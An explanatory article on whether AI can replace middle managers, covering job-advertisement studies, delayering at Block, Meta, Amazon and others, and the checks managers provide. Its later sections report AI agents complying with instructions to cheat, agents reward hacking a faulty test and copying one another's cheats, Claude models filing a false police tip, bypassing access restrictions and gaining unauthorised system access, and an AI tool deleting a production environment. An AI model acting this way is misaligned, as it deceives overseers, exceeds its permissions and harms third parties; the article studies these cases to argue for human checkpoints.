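The researchers counted job advertisements that asked for skills connected with each of the problems every organisation has to solve. Their model expresses each effect as a coefficient β, which corresponds to a percentage change of e^β − 1. For coordination, β was −0.240, so exposed companies posted 21.3% fewer such advertisements than if they had followed the trend at the other companies. The table converts all ten results this way.

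| Skill | Change in advertisements | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring work | −23.2% | Yes |
| Dividing tasks | −23.0% | Yes |
| Written communication | −21.4% | Yes |
| Coordination | −21.3% | Yes |
| Handling operational faults | −19.0% | Yes |
| Live communication | −18.5% | Yes |
| Resolving conflicts | −20.1% | No |
| Designing incentives | −13.9% | No |
| Matching people and resources to tasks | −9.2% | No |
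| Recruiting and planning staff | +17.6% | No |

Devigili and colleagues suggest that companies still rely on human judgment to allocate tasks and resolve conflicts, since demand for these skills did not change significantly. But their evidence on conflict resolution doesn't rule out a large fall. The estimated fall was about as large as the one for coordination, but it is much less precise because companies seldom ask for this skill. The average company posted about 14 such advertisements a month, compared with 53 for coordination. The true change could plausibly be anything from a 38% fall to a 3% rise. The fall became significant when the researchers instead defined exposed companies by how much non-routine mental work their industries did.

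Demand for matching people and resources to tasks may have held up better than demand for coordination. Its estimated fall was less than half as large, though this estimate is also imprecise. The result for recruiting is the least reliable, because exposed companies were already following a different trend from other companies before ChatGPT came out.

### Was it ChatGPT?

Demand for dividing tasks was already down by 23% in the first three months after ChatGPT's release. This timing raises a question about the main results, because few companies could have reorganised their work around a new chatbot by February 2023. The researchers interpret the drop as an early sign of what companies expected from AI, not as proof that AI had taken over the work.

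Another shock may have hit the exposed industries at the same time. A change in interest rates, for example, affects some companies more than others, and difference-in-differences can't remove a shock that mainly hits one group. To check for this, the researchers left out technology and professional services companies, controlled for changes in each company's size and workforce, and repeated the analysis with false release dates. The main results largely held. The release of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with a narrower use, had no comparable effect.

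After OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, the fall in demand for monitoring grew from 15% to 25%, and the fall for operational faults grew from 14% to 21%. The researchers conclude that companies were responding to better AI and not just to publicity. But companies may have needed a few months to rewrite their advertisements, and the falls for coordination and dividing tasks did not grow.

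Not all advertisements for these skills are for managers, since an analyst may also need to coordinate with other teams. But in a separate analysis, the researchers found that exposed companies also advertised fewer management jobs relative to other jobs.

Even a sharp drop in hiring reduces the number of managers slowly. A company with 1,000 managers might normally hire 100 a year to replace those who leave. If it hires 21% fewer, it will have 979 managers a year later, a drop of about 2%. The fall in advertisements is therefore compatible with the nearly flat official count. The study ends in November 2023, and AI can do far more of this work now, so the later effects may be larger.

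### Do better tools reduce the need for managers?

Earlier software suggests how large AI's effect on actual jobs might be. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* follows 3,017 listed companies from 2010 to 2019. Some adopted tools such as Jira and Smartsheet, which let colleagues see one another's tasks, deadlines and progress without going through a manager. The share of managers among their employees then fell by 3.2% relative to companies that didn't adopt the tools. If 200 of a company's 1,000 employees were managers, that would mean about six fewer managers.

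Gulati and colleagues distinguish between technology that lets managers supervise more people and technology that lets people work with less supervision. They think these tools mostly did the latter, because companies that adopted them asked ordinary recruits for the skills needed to work independently 5% to 7% more often. Companies that already wanted to give their staff more independence might also be more likely to buy the software, so the tools may not have caused all of the change.

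Technology can also add levels of management. Guadalupe and Wulf found that companies that invested more in communication technology had more levels. This fits Garicano's model, in which easier communication has that effect.

Generative AI seems to reduce some coordination. Hoffmann and colleagues found that open-source programmers with free access to GitHub Copilot spent more of their time writing code and less managing projects. GitHub gave free access only to the maintainers of its most popular projects, so the researchers could compare people just above and just below the cut-off. But these programmers coordinate with volunteers and have no staff to appraise or promote, so the result doesn't show that a company can do without the managers who supervise its employees.

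Babina and colleagues found that US companies that invested more in AI during the 2010s came to employ a larger share of junior staff and a smaller share of middle and senior managers. The AI of that decade mostly made predictions from data and could not have written a manager's emails, so generative AI may affect managers differently.

### Why some companies advertised for more managers

The findings of Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues in *AI adoption and the demand for managerial expertise* seem to contradict those of Devigili and colleagues. They analysed 375 million US job advertisements from 2010 to 2022 and measured a company's AI adoption by the share of its advertisements that asked for AI skills. When that share rose by one percentage point, the company advertised 2.5% to 7.5% more management jobs, according to Startups Magazine's *AI makes companies hire more managers*. Managers also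 made up a larger share of its vacancies. Total vacancies fell by up to 8%, and vacancies that involved neither AI nor management fell by 13%.

Some of the fall in other vacancies may come from the way the researchers measured adoption. Suppose a company advertises 1,000 jobs, ten of them for AI specialists, so its AI share is 1%. If it then advertises only 500 jobs but still wants ten specialists, its AI share doubles to 2%. This effect can't explain the rise in the number of management vacancies, however.

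The two studies of advertisements can both be right because they compare different companies at different times. Alekseeva and colleagues' data end about a month after ChatGPT's release, so nearly all the AI they cover is older. A manufacturer that used such AI to predict machine faults had to hire specialists and fit their software into its production, and might need extra managers to organise that. The published version of the paper, *Artificial intelligence adoption and the demand for managerial expertise*, reports that the link was strongest in manufacturing and at companies that spent heavily on research. Devigili and colleagues studied companies where a chatbot might do ordinary office work, whether or not those companies had hired AI specialists.

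A company might also need more managers while it introduces AI and checks the results, then fewer once the system works reliably. Xu and colleagues' model predicts a similar pattern, in which spans of control narrow before they widen. Neither study followed companies for long enough after ChatGPT's release to test this.

More vacancies don't necessarily mean more managers, either. If a company's managers start leaving twice as fast, it has to advertise twice as often just to keep the same number. That might explain why Alekseeva and colleagues found more vacancies for managers at companies that adopted AI, while Babina and colleagues found that middle managers made up a smaller share of the staff.

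The two studies of advertisements agree more closely on what companies want managers to do. Alekseeva and colleagues found that companies that adopted more AI placed less emphasis in their advertisements for managers on budgeting, planning and managing staff, and more on creativity, sales and dealing with people whose support the company needs. Devigili and colleagues found that demand fell by 23% for the skills they grouped under dividing tasks, which include planning. Companies may therefore have wanted some of the extra managers to run AI projects or win customers, while looking for fewer people to plan and supervise everyday work.

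## What happened at companies that removed layers?

Companies that have removed managers can show how the work went without them, while job advertisements only tell us whom companies hope to hire. Several of these companies removed managers long before AI could summarise meetings.

A company that announces it has replaced managers with AI usually claims that it removed layers, that AI now does the work of the people in them, and that the company is better off. Each claim needs its own evidence. Counting the layers before and after would show whether the company removed any. Finding out who or what now assigns tasks, coaches new staff and settles arguments would show whether AI took over the work. Higher profit is evidence that the company is better off only if it would have earned less with its managers still in place.

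### Google's few months without engineering managers

In 2002, when Google had a few hundred employees, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, removed the engineering managers, hoping to move ideas faster and recreate the atmosphere of graduate school. They gave up after a few months because too many people were going straight to Page with questions about expense reports and conflicts with colleagues (Garvin 2013, *How Google Sold Its Engineers on Management*).

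A chatbot could now answer the questions about expenses and suggest how to handle a dispute with a colleague, but Page would still have had to step in when neither side backed down.

Many engineers at Google remained sceptical of managers, so in 2009 its personnel analysts began Project Oxygen to find out whether managers made any difference. They compared the highest-rated and lowest-rated managers, using performance ratings and staff surveys. People who worked for the best managers were less likely to leave, and a manager's quality predicted departures better than seniority or promotions did. The analysts then interviewed managers from both groups and listed eight habits that the good ones shared, with being a good coach first and technical skill last.

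Project Oxygen compared managers with one another, so Google's only evidence about working without managers is the short trial in 2002. By 2013, according to Garvin, Google had 37,000 employees and about 6,100 managers, directors and vice presidents. That is an average span of about six direct reports, although some engineering managers had 30.

### Zappos and Valve

Zappos, an online shoe retailer owned by Amazon, spent years trying to replace managers with holacracy, a system of written rules that gives authority to roles and to groups of roles called circles. Its roughly 1,500 employees began to adopt the system in 2013. In 2015 the chief executive, Tony Hsieh, offered severance pay to anyone who didn't want to work this way. Gelles (2016), in *The Zappos Exodus Continues After a Radical Management Experiment*, reports that 18% of the staff took the offer within ten months. Including other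 departures, turnover for the year was 29%. Some who took the offer probably had no strong views on holacracy, since several months' pay would also tempt people who were already thinking of leaving.

The staff who stayed at Zappos had to redivide the work. Bernstein, Bunch and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the Holacracy Hype*, found that the average employee held 7.4 roles. That makes about 11,000 roles across the company, each with its own duties, and somebody had to keep track of them and work out what each person should earn. AI could do much of that bookkeeping today. But Zappos had also lost the managers who used to decide which of an employee's roles mattered most. Groth reported in Quartz in 2020 that the company had quietly moved away from holacracy and brought managers back.

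Valve, which makes video games, has lasted much longer without a formal hierarchy. Its *Handbook for New Employees* (2012) tells newcomers that nobody reports to anybody else and they should choose their own projects. Colleagues rank one another's contributions, and the rankings influence pay. Court documents show that Valve had only 336 employees in 2021, yet it is one of the most successful companies in its industry.

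Most of that success comes from Steam, Valve's online shop, which usually keeps 30% of what customers pay for other companies' games. This steady income means Valve can afford to let its staff start projects and abandon them. In *Half-Life: Alyx – Final Hours* (Keighley, 2020), several developers said this freedom had made it hard to finish anything large, and that they completed *Alyx* after agreeing to work on it together. Jeri Ellsworth, a former employee, said in 2013 that Valve had a hidden layer of powerful people. If she is right, some staff held authority without titles, and newcomers had to work out for themselves who they were.

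### More ideas, fewer sales

Valve might be unusual. Lee (2022), in *The Myth of the Flat Start-up*, studied a large sample of game start-ups. Those with fewer levels of hierarchy came up with more novel ideas but had less commercial success. Lee suggests that in a flat start-up the few managers have too many people to direct, while their staff get drawn into power struggles or keep exploring ideas that lead nowhere.

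Start-ups that expect to sell a lot of games may hire managers earlier, which would make managers look more useful than they are. But the explanation fits what happened at Google, where Page became the person everybody went to. It also suggests that AI might help flat companies more by warning them when a project is drifting than by generating ideas, which they already have plenty of.

Wulf (2012) concluded in *The Flattened Firm* that many large companies with fewer layers had more control at the top, even though companies often remove layers to let people lower down decide more. The study drew on interviews, data on how chief executives spend their time, and records of how many people reported to them. The average number of people reporting directly to the chief executive of a large US company rose from about five in the mid-1980s to nearly ten in the mid-2000s. A chief executive who removes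 the layer below may take over its decisions instead of passing them down.

Dorsey expects his flatter company to give employees more freedom. Wulf's research suggests checking who approves budgets and priorities after the change, because removing layers doesn't guarantee that freedom.

### Bayer's self-managed teams

The German drug and farm products company Bayer has been running one of the largest of these experiments since 2024. Its chief executive, Bill Anderson, complained in a Fortune article that year that the company's rulebook ran to 1,362 pages. He wanted to move 95% of decisions from managers to the people doing the work, who would organise themselves in small teams and plan in 90-day cycles. Dorsey and Botha later chose the same period for their directly responsible individuals, but Bayer's plan did not depend on AI.

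By the middle of 2025, Bayer had cut about 12,000 of its roughly 100,000 jobs, many of them in management. Anderson aimed to save two billion euros a year by 2026. The job cuts are well documented, and they clearly lowered staff costs.

It is much harder to tell whether Bayer's teams now make better decisions, because its profits and share price have depended heavily on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup and on the loss of patent protection for its best-selling blood thinner, Xarelto. Bayer at least shows that a large company can remove thousands of managers and other staff without waiting for AI, so a similar cut elsewhere doesn't prove that AI made it possible.

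### Block's cuts before AI was the reason

Block had been shrinking for two years before it gave AI as the reason. It had about 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey told them that the company had grown faster than its business, according to Fortune (2024). He capped headcount and laid off about 1,000 people early the next year. *Block Layoffs*, from the tracking site layoffcheck, records that he cut another 931 people, or 8% of the workforce, in March 2025.

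The March 2025 round of layoffs is the clearest example of delayering at Block. In a leaked email to staff, Dorsey wrote that 80 of the 931 people laid off were managers cut to flatten the company, and that another 193 managers would become individual contributors. He also wrote that the company was not trying to replace people with AI.

Early in February 2026, managers at Block told hundreds of employees during their annual reviews that they might lose their jobs. People familiar with the matter told Fortune (2026) that up to 10% of the workforce was at risk. On 26 February, CEO Jack Dorsey announced a much larger cut, of more than 4,000 people out of just over 10,000. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he told shareholders in a letter (Fortune, 2026). He predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO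 Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*).

Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Estrada (2026), in *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, that the company had no overall target when it chose whom to cut. She said leaders drew up plans for their own areas, with instructions to keep the systems reliable, stay within the law and still be able to deliver planned products. None of those instructions concerned the number of layers, though Dorsey said he wanted "smaller and flatter teams".

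### How many of the 4,000 were managers?

Probably fewer than half of the people Block cut were managers. A company with 10,000 employees and an average of five direct reports per manager has about 2,000 managers. If Block's managers averaged at least five reports each, dismissing all of them would have accounted for no more than half of the cuts. Fortune reported that one of the people who lost their jobs had joined only weeks earlier to build AI.

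Block would also need fewer managers because it has fewer people to manage. If spans stay the same, a 40% smaller workforce needs about 40% fewer managers, even if software does none of the managing. The same can happen wherever AI replaces front-line staff. *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthcare company that replaced its ten-person software teams with teams of three. If that company had ten such teams and one manager for every ten people, it would have gone from ten team managers to three, even though the AI only wrote code.

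Munis reports that Dorsey and Botha acknowledged that Block's move from a chain of managers to player-coaches and directly responsible individuals was at an early stage, and that parts of it would "likely break before they work". One goal was to have only two or three people between Dorsey and any employee. To show that it has reached this goal, Block would need to publish how many levels it has now and how many people report to each player-coach.

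### What employees say

Some former Block employees reject the official explanation for the layoffs. Naoko Takeda kept her job but resigned after about 70% of her own and neighbouring teams lost theirs. The only other person left on her immediate team was a new hire who had started three days earlier. HCAMag's *Inside Block's major lay-off* quotes Takeda as saying that AI had brought "very limited gains in productivity".

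HCAMag also cites The Guardian's anonymous interviews with current and former Block employees. One, who helps colleagues use AI, said that people still had to adjust about 95% of the code AI produced. Another thought that Dorsey wanted investors to see Block as an AI company rather than a cryptocurrency company. Employees also said that Block monitored how much they used AI and considered it in performance discussions.

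People who have just lost their jobs or their colleagues have reasons to be angry, and a few interviews can't represent a company of 10,000. Their accounts are most useful where they describe something specific. A new employee whose team has shrunk to two people has lost most of the people who could train her, regardless of who is right about the code. The complaint about code is already dated because AI has improved a great deal since February, and code that needs a small correction can still be useful.

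Block has since rehired a handful of the people it dismissed, too few to count as a reversal, and has cut more jobs. On 4 November it told employees in customer operations, risk operations and a training-materials team that it was reducing roles and changing some reporting lines, according to a message Business Insider saw. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, an entertainment site's account of that report, adds that the number of people affected is unknown and that Block declined to comment.

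In February Dorsey had justified one large cut by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. The new round is awkward for him, but it doesn't show that the original plan failed. Block may have found more work that its tools can do, or it may still be correcting its earlier hiring. The message mentioned "better tools" for routine tasks but didn't name AI.

### What AI does at Block

Block has more evidence that AI has taken over work in programming than in any other area. Ahuja told Estrada in March that engineers had become 40% more productive since September, and that a model for assessing lending risk, which used to take a full quarter to build, had taken a fraction of that time. In its *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Block says that AI agents helped write and review nearly all of its code changes in June. Adams (2026) reports in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization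 for financial services* that Dorsey said in August that the company was developing and releasing products faster than before the cuts.

None of this is management. Block's Managerbot, despite its name, is a product for the shops and restaurants that use Square, Block's payment service for businesses. It handles their marketing and analyses their profit margins.

Buzz, which Block released in July, has more to do with the work of middle managers. It is a shared workspace for employees and AI agents, and it logs every agent action under the identity of the agent that took it, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey's Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026). Block says it built Buzz partly to reduce "coordination drag". A log like this could spare a manager from asking who has done what. Someone would still have to judge whether an employee is ready for a harder job and decide which of two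 projects gets an engineer.

The company also stands to gain if people believe that AI made its managers unnecessary, because it now sells its internal tools to other businesses and expects its first revenue from AI tools in the last quarter of 2026. *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), published by the Spanish outlet Qué! in December, reports that Dorsey still describes the old chain of command as having slowed information down. That is a reason to want fewer managers, but evidence that AI has replaced them would also have to cover coaching, disputes and promotions.

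### Why profit can't settle the question

Block's financial results have been good since it cut 4,000 employees. In the third quarter of 2026, its gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of providing its services) was $3.23 billion, 22% more than a year earlier. Adjusted operating income, which deducts most running costs but leaves out items such as restructuring charges, rose by 92% to $923 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026).

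But Block's gross profit had been growing quickly before anyone left, and it tracked the company's lending. Block lends through Cash App, its consumer payment app, and Afterpay, which lets shoppers pay in instalments.

| Quarter | Growth in gross profit over a year | Growth in consumer lending over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 14% | 40% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 18% | 51% |
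| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 24% | 69% |
| First quarter of 2026 (cuts announced on 26 February) | 27% | 82% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 25% | 59% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 22% | 40% |

Both columns rise until the quarter in which Block announced the cuts, then fall. The slowdown doesn't show that the cuts did harm, because each quarter of 2026 is compared with a stronger quarter of 2025. A reader could not tell from gross profit alone when 40% of the staff had left.

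Lending also has a cost that gross profit leaves out. Block's losses from customers who don't repay, together with some other payment losses, rose by 65.6% to $601.7 million, as Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, report. With these figures one can work out roughly where the rise in adjusted operating income came from:

- Gross profit was about $570 million higher than a year earlier.
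- The losses were about $240 million higher, which leaves a gain of $330 million.
- Adjusted operating income rose by about $440 million, so the remaining $110 million must have come from lower spending on everything else.

About three-quarters of the improvement came from business growth and about a quarter from lower costs. 24/7 Wall St. attributes the improvement almost entirely to Cash App's lending, which seems too strong because Square's gross profit also grew, by 14%, and contributed about $140 million of the $570 million.

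Block saved money, but less than one might expect after cutting 40% of its staff. Spending on product development, which includes engineers' pay, fell by only 11%, to $636 million, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), an article from Taiwan. Many of the people who left may have worked in other areas, such as customer support. Block also gave many of the remaining employees large pay rises, and running AI agents costs money. The article interprets the lower spending and higher profit as a sign that AI is doing the work of the people who left, but they could equally be a sign that little of that work needed replacing.

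Dorsey has said that Block hired too many people during the pandemic, partly because it built separate organisations for Square and Cash App. He says Block corrected that duplication in 2024, and that overhiring alone doesn't explain the cuts. But if 2,000 of the 4,000 dismissed employees had little useful work to do, dismissing them would raise profit without any help from AI, and outsiders would see the same results as if AI had taken over 2,000 useful jobs.

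Ahuja responds that gross profit per employee rose from about $500,000 in 2019 to $1 million in 2025, and should reach $2 million in 2026. The rise up to 2025 is fair evidence that Block could grow without hiring, though a lender can also double its loans without doubling its staff. The jump to $2 million is very little evidence. Block expected gross profit to grow by 18% in 2026, which with 10,000 employees would have meant about $1.2 million each. The rest of the increase comes from dividing by 6,000 employees instead of 10,000, and would be the same whichever employees had lost their jobs.

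A company could test the effect of removing managers by keeping them in a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing the two halves a year later. The grocery chain that asked some of its store managers to talk to their staff used a similar design. Block changed everything at once, so it can only compare itself with its own past, when it lent much less money.

### Meta, Citigroup, Amazon and Cloudflare

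Other large companies relied less on theory when they removed managers. Two of them made their cuts before AI was a common explanation for doing so, and both then had a good year.

| Company | What it removed | What AI was meant to do instead | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | Several layers, with many managers becoming individual contributors | Nothing | Annual profit rose by 69% |
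| Citigroup, 2023–24 | Five of its 13 layers, and about 7,000 jobs | Nothing | Annual profit rose from $9.2 billion to $12.7 billion |
| Amazon, since 2024 | Managers, and later about 30,000 corporate jobs | Little at first | The company continued to cut |
| Cloudflare, 2026 | About 20% of staff, including middle managers | Some of the work of "measurers" | The company advertised a record number of jobs |

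Meta is the strongest case for delayering. Mark Zuckerberg explained in his *Update on Meta's Year of Efficiency* (2023) that many managers had only a few direct reports, and that removing layers would speed up the flow of information. He still wanted most managers to have no more than ten direct reports, so that they could manage each person well. By the end of the year, Meta had 22% fewer employees and its profit had risen from $23.2 billion to $39.1 billion. Meta evidently had more layers than it needed, although some of the profit growth came from an advertising market that was recovering from a bad year.

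Meta's AI team now has 50 employees per manager, five times Zuckerberg's earlier limit of ten. The good results of 2023 are not evidence that this will work too. Going from four employees per manager to ten removes slack, but going from ten to 50 means employees lose most individual attention unless the company finds another source of it.

Citigroup, a bank, is unusual because it published its number of management layers. Its chief executive, Jane Fraser, cut them from 13 to eight in a reorganisation completed in March 2024, which the bank expected to save about $1.5 billion a year. Profit rose, but this is weak evidence of the reorganisation's effect, because large one-off charges had depressed the 2023 figure.

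Amazon's cuts began in September 2024, when Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told each large division to raise its ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15% within about six months. A 15% increase means about 13% fewer managers if the number of individual contributors stays the same. According to Nolan, Jassy has argued that middle managers can slow people down and take away their sense of ownership.

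Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in late 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Its CEO, Andy Jassy, had predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years, but when investors asked about the first round of cuts, he said it was "not even really AI-driven, not right now". He attributed that round to culture and to the layers that had built up as Amazon grew. Even so, commentators often cite Amazon as an example of AI replacing managers.

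Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, linked its job cuts to AI more directly. After it cut about a fifth of its staff in 2026, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that most of those who lost their jobs were "measurers". Goldman reports that he used this word for people in middle management, finance, legal work, internal auditing and revenue recognition. He kept the "builders", such as engineers, and the people who sell. Prince's category combines managers with specialists who may manage nobody, so we can't tell from it how many layers Cloudflare removed. Cloudflare reported record revenue at the time of the cuts, but it earned that revenue while the measurers still worked there.

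Goldman mentions GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, as another company whose restructuring has added to the debate about flatter hierarchies. But restructuring can mean merging departments as well as removing managers. Nolan describes how the drug company Moderna put human resources and technology under one executive, which reduced the number of departments at the top but may have left every layer below unchanged.

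## Which checks disappear with the managers?

Cloudflare's "measurers" included internal auditors, whose whole job is to check other people's work. Middle managers also check it, but mostly while doing something else. Their job descriptions seldom mention this checking, so a company that lists a manager's tasks and hands them to software can lose the checks without deciding to.

Take the head of customer accounts at an energy supplier, who reports to a sales director and has four supervisors under her. Over a year she might do all of the following:

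- Reviewing before action: she reads a letter to 40,000 customers who are behind with their bills before it goes out, and finds that it threatens to cut off households the law protects.
- Noticing something odd: one office closes twice as many complaints as usual in a week, with no extra staff. She calls to ask how.
- Passing bad news up: she tells the director that the new billing system has been charging some people twice.
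- Refusing or slowing a wrong order: the director wants to hold back refunds until the quarter ends. She asks for that in writing, and the director drops the idea.
- Being answerable afterwards: when the regulator asks who approved the letter, she has to explain herself.

Software could do much of the reviewing and noticing. It could read every letter and compare every office, which the manager can't. Whether an AI system passes on bad news or refuses an order depends on how its developer trained it and who gives it instructions. Managers are unreliable here too, since they often soften bad news on its way up. Accountability is harder to transfer to software. The manager can lose her bonus or her job over the letter, and knowing that makes her read it more carefully.

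Checks like these also look like a poor use of time. If a manager spends 15 minutes reading each of 200 letters a year and stops one, the company can count the 50 hours she spent but not the complaints that letter would have caused.

### Who refuses a dishonest order?

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments on what happens when people hand over a task that rewards cheating. In the basic version, a participant sees the results of ten die rolls in private and reports them. Each roll earns the reported number in US cents, so a person who rolls a two can earn four more cents by reporting a six.

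In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported their own rolls. The others had to let a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls, and on what instructions | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, told exactly what to report for each number | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on example data the participant chose | About 50% |
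| A machine, given a setting between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same figures. Köbis and colleagues think the dial made cheating easier because participants didn't have to spell it out. A participant who writes "report a six when I roll a two" has to admit what he is doing, whereas turning a dial towards profit feels more like setting a target.

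When a director tells a manager to raise sales by 10%, the manager has to work out how, and may report that there is no honest way to do it. An AI system given the same target might find a dishonest way, and the director might never learn what it did.

In the experiments, people asked for about as much dishonesty from machines as from other people. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent, about a quarter of their instructions called for some cheating, with no significant difference between the two. In a second task, participants had to declare earnings taxed at 35% for the Red Cross. They intended AI agents to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%, a small but real difference.

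AI agents obeyed instructions to cheat much more often than human agents did. Köbis and colleagues recruited another 975 people to act as the human agents in the die task and paid them for following instructions. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible. AI agents carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79%.

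The human figure may make managers look more willing to refuse than they are. These agents were strangers on the internet who gave up only a small payment by refusing, while a manager may have a mortgage and a boss who decides on her promotion. But the agents didn't risk prison by misreporting a die roll, and a manager who did face that risk would have a stronger reason to refuse.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding reminders to the instructions. A general appeal to fairness and integrity helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed right after the participant's own words. Such bans are hard for a company to apply, because someone has to foresee each form of cheating and ban it. The head of customer accounts didn't need a rule to see that holding back refunds was wrong.

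All four models are now old. Newer ones may refuse more, but the study gives little reason to assume so, because GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the reminders.

### How 2026 models behave among themselves

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether newer models break an explicit rule when breaking it brings approval. Each AI agent had to write a program, and a set of automatic tests decided whether to accept it. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to work around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified. An agent cheated if it deliberately wrote code that produced the wrong answer instead of failing or reporting the faulty test.

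The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into all-AI teams that shared a record of everyone's submitted code. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid attributes the higher rate to one added sentence telling the agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

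Once there was something to copy, the record mattered far more. The figures below come from several experiments with the same model.

| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by other agents | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
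| A cheat with no verdict, with the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The AI reviewer let through only one cheat out of 172. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves, although almost all of them could also see that the reviewer had rejected it. A human manager who caught the first cheat could have told the whole team to stop and asked somebody to repair the test. The reviewer only accepted or rejected each piece of work, so the faulty test stayed in place and agents could still see how to cheat on it.

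Honest agents did reduce cheating when they spoke up early. In another experiment, one cheat that the system had not ruled on led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when one honest agent posted a warning, and to 2 with two warnings. After the system had accepted a cheat, most agents ignored the warning. Honest agents in these teams could warn the others but had no authority to withdraw the test or overturn the decision.

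Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Whether cheating spreads this widely evidently depends a lot on the task.

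It also depends on the model. In the 84 trials where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test every time. Most human teams would probably do worse, although Vaid tested no people. The result may not hold everywhere, because another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A company that wants its agents to check one another would have to test its chosen model on the work the agents will do.

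Programming with one broken test is a narrow setting, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But office rules can have similar flaws. If a complaint counts as resolved once somebody closes the file, staff can close files without resolving the complaints. A manager who sees one office closing twice as many files as usual may realise that this is happening.

### A false tip to the police

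On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up a lead in a real murder case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had set the model to generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form as though it might know something about the case.

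Loupia (2026) reports in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* that the tip took two months to come to light. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude had sent it. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. The harm was slight because the tip had never reached an investigator, which was luck on Anthropic's part.

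The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody's server, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required payment or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. The company has since cut off internet access for its internal evaluations.

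A more serious case took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests of hacking ability in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake made this untrue. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026. A search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it, and Anthropic discovered it in August.

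Nothing suggests that Anthropic had removed managers who would otherwise have caught any of this. The tests were automated and too numerous for any manager to follow action by action. The cases show what can happen when an AI agent can act on the outside world with no checkpoint, a point at which a person can notice, question, stop or escalate an action before it does harm. Almost anyone who saw a made-up message to homicide detectives before it went out would have stopped it. At a company that gave its agents the work of the head of customer accounts, the equivalent would be 40,000 letters sent without a checkpoint.

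### Amazon's outages

Amazon's incidents are more relevant, because Amazon had been cutting both managers and other staff. In mid-December 2025, engineers let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes to a system that Amazon Web Services customers use to work out their costs. Kiro deleted the system's environment in order to rebuild it, and the system was down for 13 hours, according to Financial Times reporting quoted in Briefly's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon has since attributed the outage to "user error". That may be fair, because somebody gave the tool permission, but a colleague who read the plan first would probably have questioned the deletion.

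In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours. The company blamed an erroneous "software code deployment", the Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. A briefing note for a meeting about that and other failures listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors behind a run of incidents. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

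Amazon disputes much of this, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved code written by AI. In that one case, Fortune reports, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated page of the company's internal wiki. This is an ordinary mistake. Longtime employees tend to know which pages are out of date and can warn an engineer who asks.

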